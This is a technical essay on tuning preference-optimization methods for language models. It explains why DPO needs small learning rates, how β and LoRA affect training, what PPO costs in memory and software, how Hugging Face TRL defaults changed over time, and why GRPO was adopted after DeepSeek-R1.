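Whether these distances are large depends on the size of the weights. Most weight matrices in Mistral 7B take 4,096 inputs, and a layer keeps its outputs about as large as its inputs if its weights are around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Real weights vary a good deal, but this figure is adequate for a comparison. Zephyr's DPO run could change a typical weight by at most a tenth of its size. At a learning rate of 5e-5, the limit is nearly ten times the weight's size, so the step size no longer keeps the model near its starting point. At 3e-4, even random updates, which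 teach the model nothing, would add up to changes almost as large as the weights.

Changing weights by a tenth of their size can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.016. If the signs are random, most of the sum cancels and the output is about 1. The changes from a training step need not cancel, because the optimizer can adjust every weight to push the output the same way. In the worst case, one step at 5e-7 shifts the output by $4{,}096\times5\times10^{-7}$, or about 0.002. One step at 5e-5 shifts it by 0.2, and one at 3e-4 by 1.2, which is more than the original output. This suggests that wider models need smaller learning rates, since they have more inputs to add up.

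Given this arithmetic, it isn't surprising that 3e-4 ruins a model when all its weights are being trained. But the arithmetic also applies to SFT, which worked at 2e-5, so it doesn't explain why DPO needs a much smaller rate than SFT.

### Why DPO tolerates less movement than SFT

DPO probably needs a smaller learning rate than SFT because of its loss. SFT raises the probability of a particular good answer, so if too large a step makes that answer less likely, the loss goes up and the following steps correct the error. But the DPO loss can go down while both answers become less likely, and then nothing in the next step corrects the drop.

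Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, showed this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback. The gap widened and the model ranked more pairs correctly, but the chosen answers became much less likely than at the start. Across models trained with various settings, AlpacaEval 2.0 scores improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then got worse as the decline continued. Some decline was evidently useful, because a penalty that forbade any gave worse models than ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed a fixed amount of decline before their penalty applied. A small learning rate has a similar but cruder effect, because it limits how far the model can drift before the data runs out.

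The loss also adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so an answer's length affects the training signal, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Small changes per token can therefore add up to a large gap. With β at 0.1, the model needs a gap of 22 to give a label a probability of 90%. If both answers have 300 tokens, it can reach that gap by raising the log-probability of each token in the chosen answer by 0.037 and lowering that of each token in the rejected one by the same amount, which changes each token's probability by about 4%.

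The sum matters because DPO has so little distance to cover that a large step overshoots. The small learning rate does not compensate for large gradients produced by the sum, because Adam divides out the gradient's size.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. It applies DPO to paraphrase detection, where the chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the wrong one. The learning rate made little difference there, although the smallest value tried, 5e-6, did slightly better than the others. Answers that short have few token log-probabilities to sum. But the task and the model also differ from ordinary chat training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

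The third feature is that the model already writes fluent answers when DPO begins, and DPO only has to shift it towards some of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that DPO and six other algorithms changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in ten models and left the rest effectively unchanged. The changed parameters were spread over nearly all the weight matrices.

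The small learning rate itself may cause some of that sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.016 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that has moved by 0.00002, the typical distance under random pushes at Zephyr's rate, rounds back to its old value and appears unchanged. If the software also makes its updates directly in this format, every step of 5e-7 is rounded away too, and a learning rate that is right in theory has almost no effect on most weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore searches for the best SFT and DPO rates separately for training with a 32-bit copy of the weights and for training with direct 16-bit updates.

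Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Pre-DPO* that the weight $w$ in the gradient also starts at 0.5 for every pair. The first steps therefore push equally hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly and pairs it gets wrong. This is another reason to keep those steps small, as Zephyr's warm-up did.

Adam's step size and the shape of the loss follow from the mathematics, and Chen and colleagues demonstrated the rise and fall in quality. But it is a conjecture that these features together put the best learning rate near 1e-6 rather than, say, 1e-5. Testing it would require varying the length of the answers, the optimizer and the starting model one at a time, and finding the best learning rate in each case.

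### Why LoRA takes larger rates

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, to an original weight matrix $W$ and trains only those two:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $r$ is the rank (the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$), and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with small random numbers. At the first step only $B$ changes, and that change is multiplied by the small entries of $A$ before it affects the model's output.

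The earlier example can be redone for LoRA, using a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1, a rank of 8 and $\alpha$ of 16. $A$ turns the 4,096 inputs into eight numbers of about 0.5 each. One Adam step on $B$ then shifts an output by roughly eight times the learning rate, while a step of full training could shift it by 4,096 times the learning rate. So a first LoRA step at 5e-5 changes the output less than a first full step at 5e-7. This is a worst-case estimate for one layer, and LoRA steps change the output more as $B$ grows and $A$ starts to move, but it shows why LoRA and full-training learning rates should not be compared directly.

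Published LoRA runs use learning rates that would be worryingly high in full training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports 5e-5 for a model with 4 billion parameters, with the same rank and $\alpha$ as in the example, although it also divides each log-probability by the answer's length. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares several rates on a model with 8 billion parameters. The best was 2e-5, forty times Zephyr's rate, which gave 73.7% accuracy. At 5e-6, ten times Zephyr's rate, the model learned too slowly and reached 70.5%, while 5e-5 caused gradient spikes on pairs that involved refusals.

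This makes example code a risky source of settings. Someone who copied the default of 5e-4 from Hugging Face's LoRA script into full training would have started at 1,000 times Zephyr's rate.

### Mahadik and colleagues' grid

The most thorough study of DPO's settings came three years after Zephyr. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β together while training Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same SFT stage and then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 preference pairs, about 2,031 steps. The researchers trained all five sizes with every combination of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They extended the grid where it seemed necessary, to learning rates as low as 8e-8 for the largest model and as high as 8e-6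 for most of the others. Including some runs on Llama models and a second dataset, the DPO training and evaluation took 11,849 hours on H100 GPUs.

Mahadik and colleagues scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four of them (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and an Elo rating) test chat, with another language model as judge. As in chess, a difference in Elo points translates into a probability of winning. The other seven benchmarks are static tests with fixed scoring rules, including tests of school science, mathematics, common sense and whether a model obeys formatting instructions.

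The 4-billion-parameter model shows how much the settings matter. Across sixteen combinations, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6, the best and worst models differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was 176 points. The worst combinations scored below the SFT model, so skipping DPO would have been better than using them. None of these learning rates was unreasonable, since the highest was only eight times the DPO paper's default and less than half the rate of Zephyr's SFT stage.

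The best learning rate also depended on the model's size, the test and the data. The first three columns of results below come from the full grid for each size, and the last column comes from the nine shared combinations.

| Model size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat only | Static only | All eleven, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6 | 8e-6 | 4e-6 | 4e-6 |
| 1.7B | 8e-6 | 4e-6 | 8e-6 | 4e-6 |
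| 4B | 2e-6 | 4e-7 | 2e-6 | 4e-6 |
| 8B | 1e-6 | 4e-7 | 4e-6 | 4e-6 |
| 14B | 4e-7 | 4e-7 | 4e-6 | 4e-6 |

On all benchmarks together, the best rate falls by a factor of 20 between the 1.7B and 14B models. This is consistent with the argument about wider layers, though the smallest model doesn't fit the pattern. The best rate often differs between chat and static tests. The best rate for chat is a fifth of the best for static tests at 4B and a tenth at 8B and 14B. Two groups could therefore draw different conclusions from the same runs about which settings work, if one judged the models by chat and the other by static tests.

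#### Misleading validation loss

A developer who doesn't know the right learning rate would normally try several and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, the loss on pairs held back from training. Mahadik and colleagues found that this works badly for DPO. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst. Picking the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 on all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst in the grid for chat.

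Part of the trouble is that the loss depends on β multiplied by the gap, so two models with very different gaps can have the same loss if their values of β differ. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose drift from the reference model differed several-fold. Even among runs with the same β, Mahadik and colleagues found correlations between loss and benchmark scores that ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size. A low validation loss means that the model separates chosen from rejected answers well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model writes good ones.

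Their preliminary runs suggest how this could have misled people in 2023. Before building the grid, the group ran an automated search for the learning rate and β that gave the lowest validation loss, with 20 trials per model size. At 4B, the search selected a learning rate of 2.6e-5. That model had the best static scores of the 19 with complete results, but it ranked 16th for chat. In the main grid, the best learning rate for chat at 4B was 4e-7, 65 times smaller, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two sets of runs began from different SFT models. If DPO behaved similarly on the models of 2023, a team that carefully tuned its learning rate in the standard way could have chosen one that was far too high, and would have taken the falling loss as a sign that training was going well.

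#### Carrying settings from one model or dataset to another

Developers often tune on a small model and reuse the settings on a larger one. In this study, that worked unreliably. The best shared setting for the 0.6B model was also the best for the 1.7B model, but it was almost the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997, and tolerable for the 8B model, with a regret of 0.287. Settings didn't transfer reliably between model families either, even at similar sizes. The ranking of settings for the 8B Qwen3 model was negatively correlated with the ranking for Llama 3.1 8B.

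Changing the data had an even larger effect. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations with UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr and Tülu 2. Every model size did best overall at 4e-6, the highest rate in the shared grid. For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on the first dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa.

This looks odd next to Zephyr, which used UltraFeedback with a model of similar size and succeeded at 5e-7. The number of steps may explain much of the difference. UltraFeedback is the smaller dataset, and with 128 pairs in a batch, one epoch took Mahadik and colleagues only about 469 steps, while Zephyr took about 6,000. Multiplying the peak rate by the number of steps gives 0.0019 for the 8B model on UltraFeedback, 0.0020 for the same model on the larger dataset, and 0.0030 for Zephyr. The three learning rates differ by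 up to a factor of eight, but these products differ by less than a factor of two. So the models may have needed a similar total amount of change to their weights, and the data may have mattered mostly because it affected the number of steps. This is a conjecture, since the products for some other model sizes fit less well, and the study changed the content and the amount of data together, so it can't separate their effects.

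If total movement is what matters, that would help explain why Zephyr's settings worked unchanged on Tülu 2's 70-billion-parameter model, since Ivison and colleagues changed the model but kept the dataset and the number of epochs. Still, Mahadik and colleagues' results on model size suggest that this success was lucky, or at least not something to count on.

The study does offer a way to find good settings without copying them or finishing every run. After about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings was already close to the final one, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 for models up to 8B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the settings that led at that point also finished first. In simulated automated searches, several methods did better than trying settings at random when there was time for about eight full runs in a row, two at a time, but none did when there was time for only about two runs in total.

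#### Limits of the study

Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much scores would vary between identical runs with different random seeds. Only the Qwen3 models form a proper series of sizes. Many of the best settings were at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum could lie outside it. On the first dataset, the best overall β at every size was 0.01, the lowest value tested, and on UltraFeedback the best learning rate was always the highest tested. Language models judged all the chat tests. Two different judges largely agreed on the ranking of settings for models of 1.7B and above but disagreed at 0.6B, so it is doubtful that very small models can stand in for larger ones when tuning.

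None of this changes the main finding that a fourfold or eightfold change in the learning rate, within the range experts consider sensible, can decide whether DPO helps. The grid supports the story about 2023 in one respect, because nearly all the best rates lie between 4e-7 and 8e-6, far below 3e-4. But it counts against the idea that Zephyr's developers had found the one right learning rate. Later developers have used rates in the same region but haven't settled on one value. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak learning rate of 9e-7 for DPO, with β at 0.5. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a new search over the learning rate, β and batch size for its own models.

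### Sensitivity to β

Mahadik and colleagues advise tuning the learning rate and β together, whereas Pan and colleagues tuned β at a fixed learning rate and then tuned the learning rate. The order can matter because the DPO gradient has β as a factor, so in practice β also affects the size of the steps, even though the two settings have separate roles in theory.

Kruzhilov worked out what this does under plain gradient descent. The push on the gap $\Delta$ between the two log-ratios has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Suppose training effectively stops on a pair once this falls below some small tolerance $\tau$. Solving for the gap at that point gives

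$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

When β is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. The gap is largest when β is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. Experiments with Qwen3-4B matched this pattern. Drift from the reference model was 0.54 per token with β at 0.01 and 0.83 with β at 0.002, but the model stayed close to its reference when β was even smaller. So lowering β can keep the model closer to its reference, even though it should let the model drift further.

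Adam removes most of this effect by dividing out the size of the gradient, and that experiment used lower values of β than most people do. Kruzhilov found the same stalling under AdamW only when β was very small. So in ordinary DPO runs, a lower β generally means more drift, but β and the learning rate are not quite independent.

Other studies find large differences between ordinary values of β. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports results for five values, with DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at 19.2% when β was 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B and found that only 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench. Other values did much worse, some scoring below the SFT model, even though the training curves and the validation results on similar data looked alike across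 all values.

These results seem to conflict with Zephyr's, which also started from Mistral 7B, used UltraFeedback and improved clearly with a β of 0.1. Liao and colleagues used Zephyr's SFT recipe too, but their batches were four times as large. The best β probably depends on the other settings. If so, the range of 0.1 to 0.5 recommended in the DPO authors' guide was reasonable for their own runs, but a developer who used it with a different batch size or number of steps could still have got a poor model.

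Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, looked at the whole spread of results, not only the best one. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with learning rates up to 2e-5, one or three epochs and five values of β. The project used about 86,000 GPU hours. They trained on one safety dataset and tested on another, with a reward model as judge. DPO's best run was about as good as the best run of either other method they tried. But its results dropped sharply between the best setting and the 75th percentile, and many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. Lower values of β gave better results on average, but the results also varied more.

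### Methods designed to need less tuning

One rival method in that comparison was DPO with each log-ratio divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Ahrabian and colleagues found it steadier than ordinary DPO across settings. This fits the idea that DPO is delicate partly because it sums over whole answers, though dividing by length also changes what the model learns about long answers.

The other was SimPO, a 2024 method that has no reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by at least a fixed margin, γ. This replaces one sensitive setting with another. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train Pythia-2.8B on pairs whose two answers were close in quality. The model's win rate was 3.2% with γ at 6 and 49.5% with γ at 1. On pairs with a clear gap in quality, the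 same change in γ had almost no effect.

Several groups have tried to automate the choice of the sensitive setting. Fan and colleagues replace β and γ with a single target, ξ. They divide the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels β and keeps the result between −1 and 1. They then set ξ at a high percentile of the values the model produces before training. Moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 57.5% to 56.4%. But the user still has to decide whether a dataset contains mostly close or mostly clear-cut pairs, because the recommended percentile differs between the two. Fan and colleagues also tested only values near the recommended ones.

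Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, lets the margin vary from pair to pair. It measures how much more likely each answer is with the prompt than without it. When this comparison strongly favours the chosen answer, the pair gets a small margin and training soon stops pushing on it. Other pairs get a larger margin. RMiPO still needs a minimum and a maximum margin, and it keeps β.

*LSC-DPO* shows most clearly how much such methods help, because it tests three of them and plain DPO under the same change in β.

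| Method | β starts at 0.01 | β starts at 0.1 | β starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| ε-DPO | 19.6 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 19.1 | 15.2 |

The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. β-DPO and ε-DPO both adjust β during training, but they still depend on its starting value, and when it starts at 0.8 they do little better than plain DPO. LSC-DPO holds up much better, though it also loses a third of its score. The paper proposes LSC-DPO, so its developers had more reason to get it working well than to do the same for the other methods.

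Kruzhilov proposes a more modest fix, rewriting the loss so that β no longer affects the size of the steps but the best possible model stays the same. The user still has to choose both β and the learning rate, but changing one disturbs the other less. All of these methods still need a learning rate, and nothing in their design would make 3e-4 workable for training all of a model's weights.

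## Missing software and hardware

People who tried DPO in 2023 had working code but mostly lacked the right settings. RLHF with PPO was harder to adopt because, for several years, most groups outside a few companies lacked reliable code, a language model worth training, preference data and enough GPU memory.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The experiments did not use PPO, which OpenAI published a month later.

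The main thing missing in 2017 was a language model good enough to benefit from the method. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was published in June 2017, the same month as the method, and GPT-2 followed in February 2019. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the tone of the model's continuations. It did less well at summarization, where it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, even with 60,000 comparisons.

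Ziegler and colleagues also describe how a small coding mistake ruined a training run. A change to the program flipped the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model wrote fluent English but was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

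*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and people preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 320 GPU-days. In March 2022, InstructGPT extended the approach from summarization to general instructions, with models of up to 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the PPO stage for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. PPO therefore needed less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining, but very few organizations had a model like GPT-3 to start from.

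The few companies that had the necessary software and hardware moved quickly. Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with PPO in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. Outside such companies, no one reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization results in the open until 2024.

### What a PPO run needs

A PPO run uses up to four models:

- the language model in training
- the frozen reference model, which the software needs for the drift penalty
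- the reward model, also frozen
- the value function, which trains alongside the language model

The value function helps to assign credit. The reward model scores a whole answer, but training has to determine which of its hundreds of tokens to encourage. The value function reads an unfinished answer and predicts its final score. Suppose it predicts 1.5 just before a certain token, and the answer finally earns 2.0. That token then gets a credit, or advantage, of 0.5. (Real implementations also use the predictions at later tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy.)

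PPO then adjusts the probability of each token so as to increase

$$\min\big(u_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and $u_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping keeps the model from changing too much based on one batch. When $c$ is 0.2, a common value, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The model must then write new answers before training can raise it further.

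The four models take up a lot of memory. Training with AdamW in the usual mixed precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. For models with 7 billion parameters, the minimum is as follows, not counting memory for the text itself.

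| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| PPO, value function sharing the language model's network | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| PPO, separate value function | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |

The larger A100 has 80 GB of memory, so full PPO needs at least four of them and DPO needs two. Sharing one network between the language model and the value function saves nearly half the memory, and TRL's PPO trainer did this. But many successful industrial recipes used an entirely separate model for the value function, as Lambert noted in Interconnects in November 2023. People who learned PPO from TRL, the main open library, therefore learned a variant that used less memory than those recipes.

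PPO also has to generate text throughout training. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, which is 14 GB for a 7B model. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 500-token answer takes at least 3.5 seconds. DPO trains on finished answers, so the model can process all their tokens in one pass.

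Generating many answers at once is more efficient, but each unfinished answer takes up memory, and PPO already uses most of what is available. vLLM, an open generation engine released in June 2023, manages this memory so that more answers fit. Its developers reported up to 24 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library. But because the engine is separate from the training program, it needs a new copy of the weights after each update, and other developers had to do more work to connect the two.

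### Small choices in the code

PPO's equations leave many decisions to the programmer, and researchers knew before InstructGPT that these decisions mattered. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots and found that most of PPO's advantage came from details of the code that the PPO paper barely discussed, not from the clipping that defines the algorithm. *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a Google study from the same year, varied more than 50 such choices and trained 250,000 agents to measure their effects.

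For language models, the closest equivalents came later and were much smaller. In October 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which they reproduced OpenAI's 2019 results with GPT-2. Part of OpenAI's original data was no longer available, so they had to substitute similar datasets. They also found that the choice of programming library affected training, because OpenAI had used TensorFlow and almost everyone else had moved to PyTorch. Both libraries offer Adam, but they add the small constant ε at different points in the calculation. In PyTorch's terms, TensorFlow's version divides by

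$$\sqrt{\hat v}+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{\,t}}}$$

instead of $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, where $\hat v$ is the corrected average of the squared gradients and $t$ is the step number. At the first step, this makes ε about 32 times larger. After 1,000 steps, the factor is down to 1.3.

This makes no difference for weights with large gradients. But if a weight's gradient is 0.00001, the same size as ε in OpenAI's code, PyTorch's first step is half the learning rate, while TensorFlow's is 3% of it. Huang, Liu and von Werra found that PyTorch's Adam made more aggressive updates early in training and moved the model further from its reference. So someone could copy every setting in OpenAI's paper and still get a different run.

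The main replication study, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, followed in March 2024. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization work from scratch with Pythia models and listed more than 20 details that they considered important. Several concern how an answer ends. If the program uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, it ignores both when computing the loss, and the model never learns to stop. During PPO, the researchers gave a fixed low score to any answer that didn't finish, to train the model to end its answers. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO depends on comparing the probabilities from different passes over the same text, and dropout makes these differ even when the model is the same.

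With these details in place, quality rose with model size, as OpenAI had reported, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. This is good evidence that the details are sufficient, but much weaker evidence about which ones are necessary, because the researchers adopted most of them together.

### Why open versions took so long

The timing of open RLHF work suggests that developers were waiting for a base model more than for a PPO program. The first commit to Hugging Face's TRL library was more than six years old when *TRL v1.0* (2026) appeared in March 2026, so work on the library had begun by early 2020, within months of Ziegler and colleagues' paper. TRL was initially meant to run PPO on GPT-2. Hugging Face's main demonstration of RLHF on a larger model, StackLLaMA, came only in April 2023, two months after Meta released LLaMA, the first widely available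 base model of that quality.

The cost of preference data was another obstacle. Lambert argued in Interconnects that PPO works when the reward model is general and slightly underfit, because the language model then finds it harder to exploit. He estimated that a dataset broad enough to train such a reward model would cost on the order of millions of dollars, and gave this as the reason for so little open replication. UltraFeedback made preference data much cheaper, but not until October 2023.

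The available code was still changing in 2023. According to PyUp's copy of the release notes, the TRL release that introduced the DPO trainer that August also fixed errors in how PPO handled certain batch sizes and changed how it could calculate the drift penalty. This helps explain why Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find a public PPO chat model that beat its base model.

Base models, data and code all improved between February and October 2023, so the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered. Going by InstructGPT's compute figures, a lack of computing power was unlikely to be the main obstacle for any group that could afford a large base model. But a university group with two or three GPUs didn't have enough memory to run full PPO on a 7B model.

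### Library defaults also carry knowledge

DPO removed most of these requirements, but Zephyr still came five months after the paper, probably in part because developers who pasted the DPO loss into an existing program kept that program's learning rate. A ready-made trainer can cause the same problem, because users tend to keep default settings they don't recognize as important.

TRL's DPO trainer builds on the general trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The general trainer's default learning rate is 5e-5. The learning rate for DPO changed as follows:

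| Place in TRL | Version or date | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early example for GPT-2 | 2023 | 1e-3 |
| LoRA example for Llama 2 | As of January 2024 | 5e-4 |
| Default of the DPO trainer | Version 0.9.4, June 2024 | 5e-5 |
| Default of the DPO trainer | By early 2025 | 1e-6 |
| Example command for full training | Later script | 5e-7 |

The GPT-2 example is the most surprising because it trains all of the model's weights, without LoRA, at a learning rate a thousand times the one in the DPO paper.

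Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide for TRL 0.9.4, shows that the default learning rate was still 5e-5 eight months after Zephyr. Its basic example sets β to 0.1 but doesn't change the learning rate, so anyone who ran it trained at 100 times Zephyr's rate and without a warm-up. The guide describes about ten variants of the DPO loss but contains no advice on the learning rate. This omission is odd because several people who built Zephyr also worked on TRL, and they had published Zephyr's settings in November 2023 in the Alignment Handbook, a separate collection of recipes. Users could get the right value from the same organization, but only if they knew to look in the handbook.

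Hugging Face's TRL library changed its default learning rate to 1e-6, the DPO paper's own value, at some point after June 2024 and before March 2025. That was between one and two years after the paper. A later copy of the *TRL documentation* gives the new default and describes an option called WPO, which TRL's release notes place in version 0.12.0, from November 2024. The same copy has old defaults for two other options, which version 0.16.0 replaced in March 2025, so it predates that version.

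Users did copy the examples. Clay writes of starting from the Llama 2 script. So, apparently, did whoever trained *dpo-llama2-deprecated*, a Llama 2 chat model whose card records the same learning rate of 5e-4. After 100 steps, this model ranked 79% of held-out pairs correctly, and its chosen answers had become more likely, not less. These are healthy figures, and they fit the earlier explanation of why LoRA tolerates larger rates. (They don't show whether the model wrote good answers, and the card gives no chat scores.)

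The same learning rate worked less well without LoRA. One user adapted the script to train all the weights of a small T5 model and kept the default of 5e-4. The model had the trivial task of answering with a single letter, depending on how often "the" appeared in a sentence. SFT had worked, but after DPO the model kept repeating the letter, and longer training made it worse. The learning rate may not be the only cause, since a fault in how the program marked the end of an answer could also produce repetition. The user suspected neither and asked what was wrong with the procedure.

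The Llama 2 script contains settings from an older model. It lists seven kinds of layer for LoRA to train, but four of the names belong to GPT-J and don't exist in Llama 2. The software skips names it can't find, so a user could believe LoRA was training most of the network when it was training only three of the matrices in each attention layer. The script also loads the model twice. Clay had expected the trained model and the reference model to share one set of weights, since LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, but later found that each took its own memory.

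Better defaults don't remove the problem, because a single learning rate can't suit training both with and without LoRA. An example in Mintlify's *dpo trainer* adds LoRA but sets no learning rate, so it runs at the new default of 1e-6. That is probably too low, since a LoRA run at five times this rate learned too slowly in the comparison of legal reward models described earlier.

The documentation can also misinform users about whether a run has worked. In a later edition of its guide, from shortly before version 0.29, Hugging Face tells users that a rising reward margin means the model is improving and giving better responses. But Mahadik and colleagues found that models that separated the pairs well often wrote worse answers. For example, in the guide's own sample output, a model with half a billion parameters explains what Hugging Face is by giving nearly the same sentence three times,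 after a three-minute run on eight GPUs. A model this small might have repeated itself anyway, but the margin would not show the repetition.

### GRPO, from February 2024 to January 2025

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a version of PPO without a value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it in the *DeepSeekMath* paper in February 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

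$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. For a 7B model, dropping the value function saves 112 GB of memory. If a program checks the answers, the reward model can be dropped too, which reduces memory use to 126 GB, the same as DPO.

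DeepSeek kept using GRPO in its V2 and V3 models during 2024. The first prominent outside use came about seven months after GRPO was published, when Alibaba's Qwen team used it for Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024. Most other groups adopted it only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and DeepSeek published the weights and described how it trained the model. TRL gained a GRPO trainer the same month. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, an open attempt to reproduce R1, dates from 28 January, according to a list of the company's posts.

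Checkable rewards are one possible explanation for the eleven months between *DeepSeekMath* and R1. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a trained reward model, as in classic RLHF. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek used simple rules that compared the final answer with a known solution and checked the format. This removed the need for preference data and made the reward much harder to exploit. But public sets of mathematics problems with answers had existed since 2021, and the Allen Institute for AI had trained Tülu 3 with checkable rewards in November 2024, using PPO. Others could already check answers, but they lacked evidence of how much training this way could improve a model.

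Stronger base models have a better claim, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong: every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers is useful with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

The chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 99.7% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time, but only 15% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Most of the text a weak model generates is therefore wasted. In DeepSeek's tests, reinforcement learning also worked better on a larger model. R1-Zero, built on a 671-billion-parameter base model, scored 71% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47%, while training the same Qwen model to imitate R1's answers gave 73%.

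Slow generation was a problem, but it probably wasn't what kept people from using GRPO. vLLM was already available in 2024, and groups with engineers could connect it to a training program. In TRL, the rush to use GRPO came first and led to the software improvements. The release notes for TRL 0.16.0 list a change that made GRPO six times faster by using each batch of answers for several updates, and in June 2025 Hugging Face described running vLLM on the same GPUs as the training.

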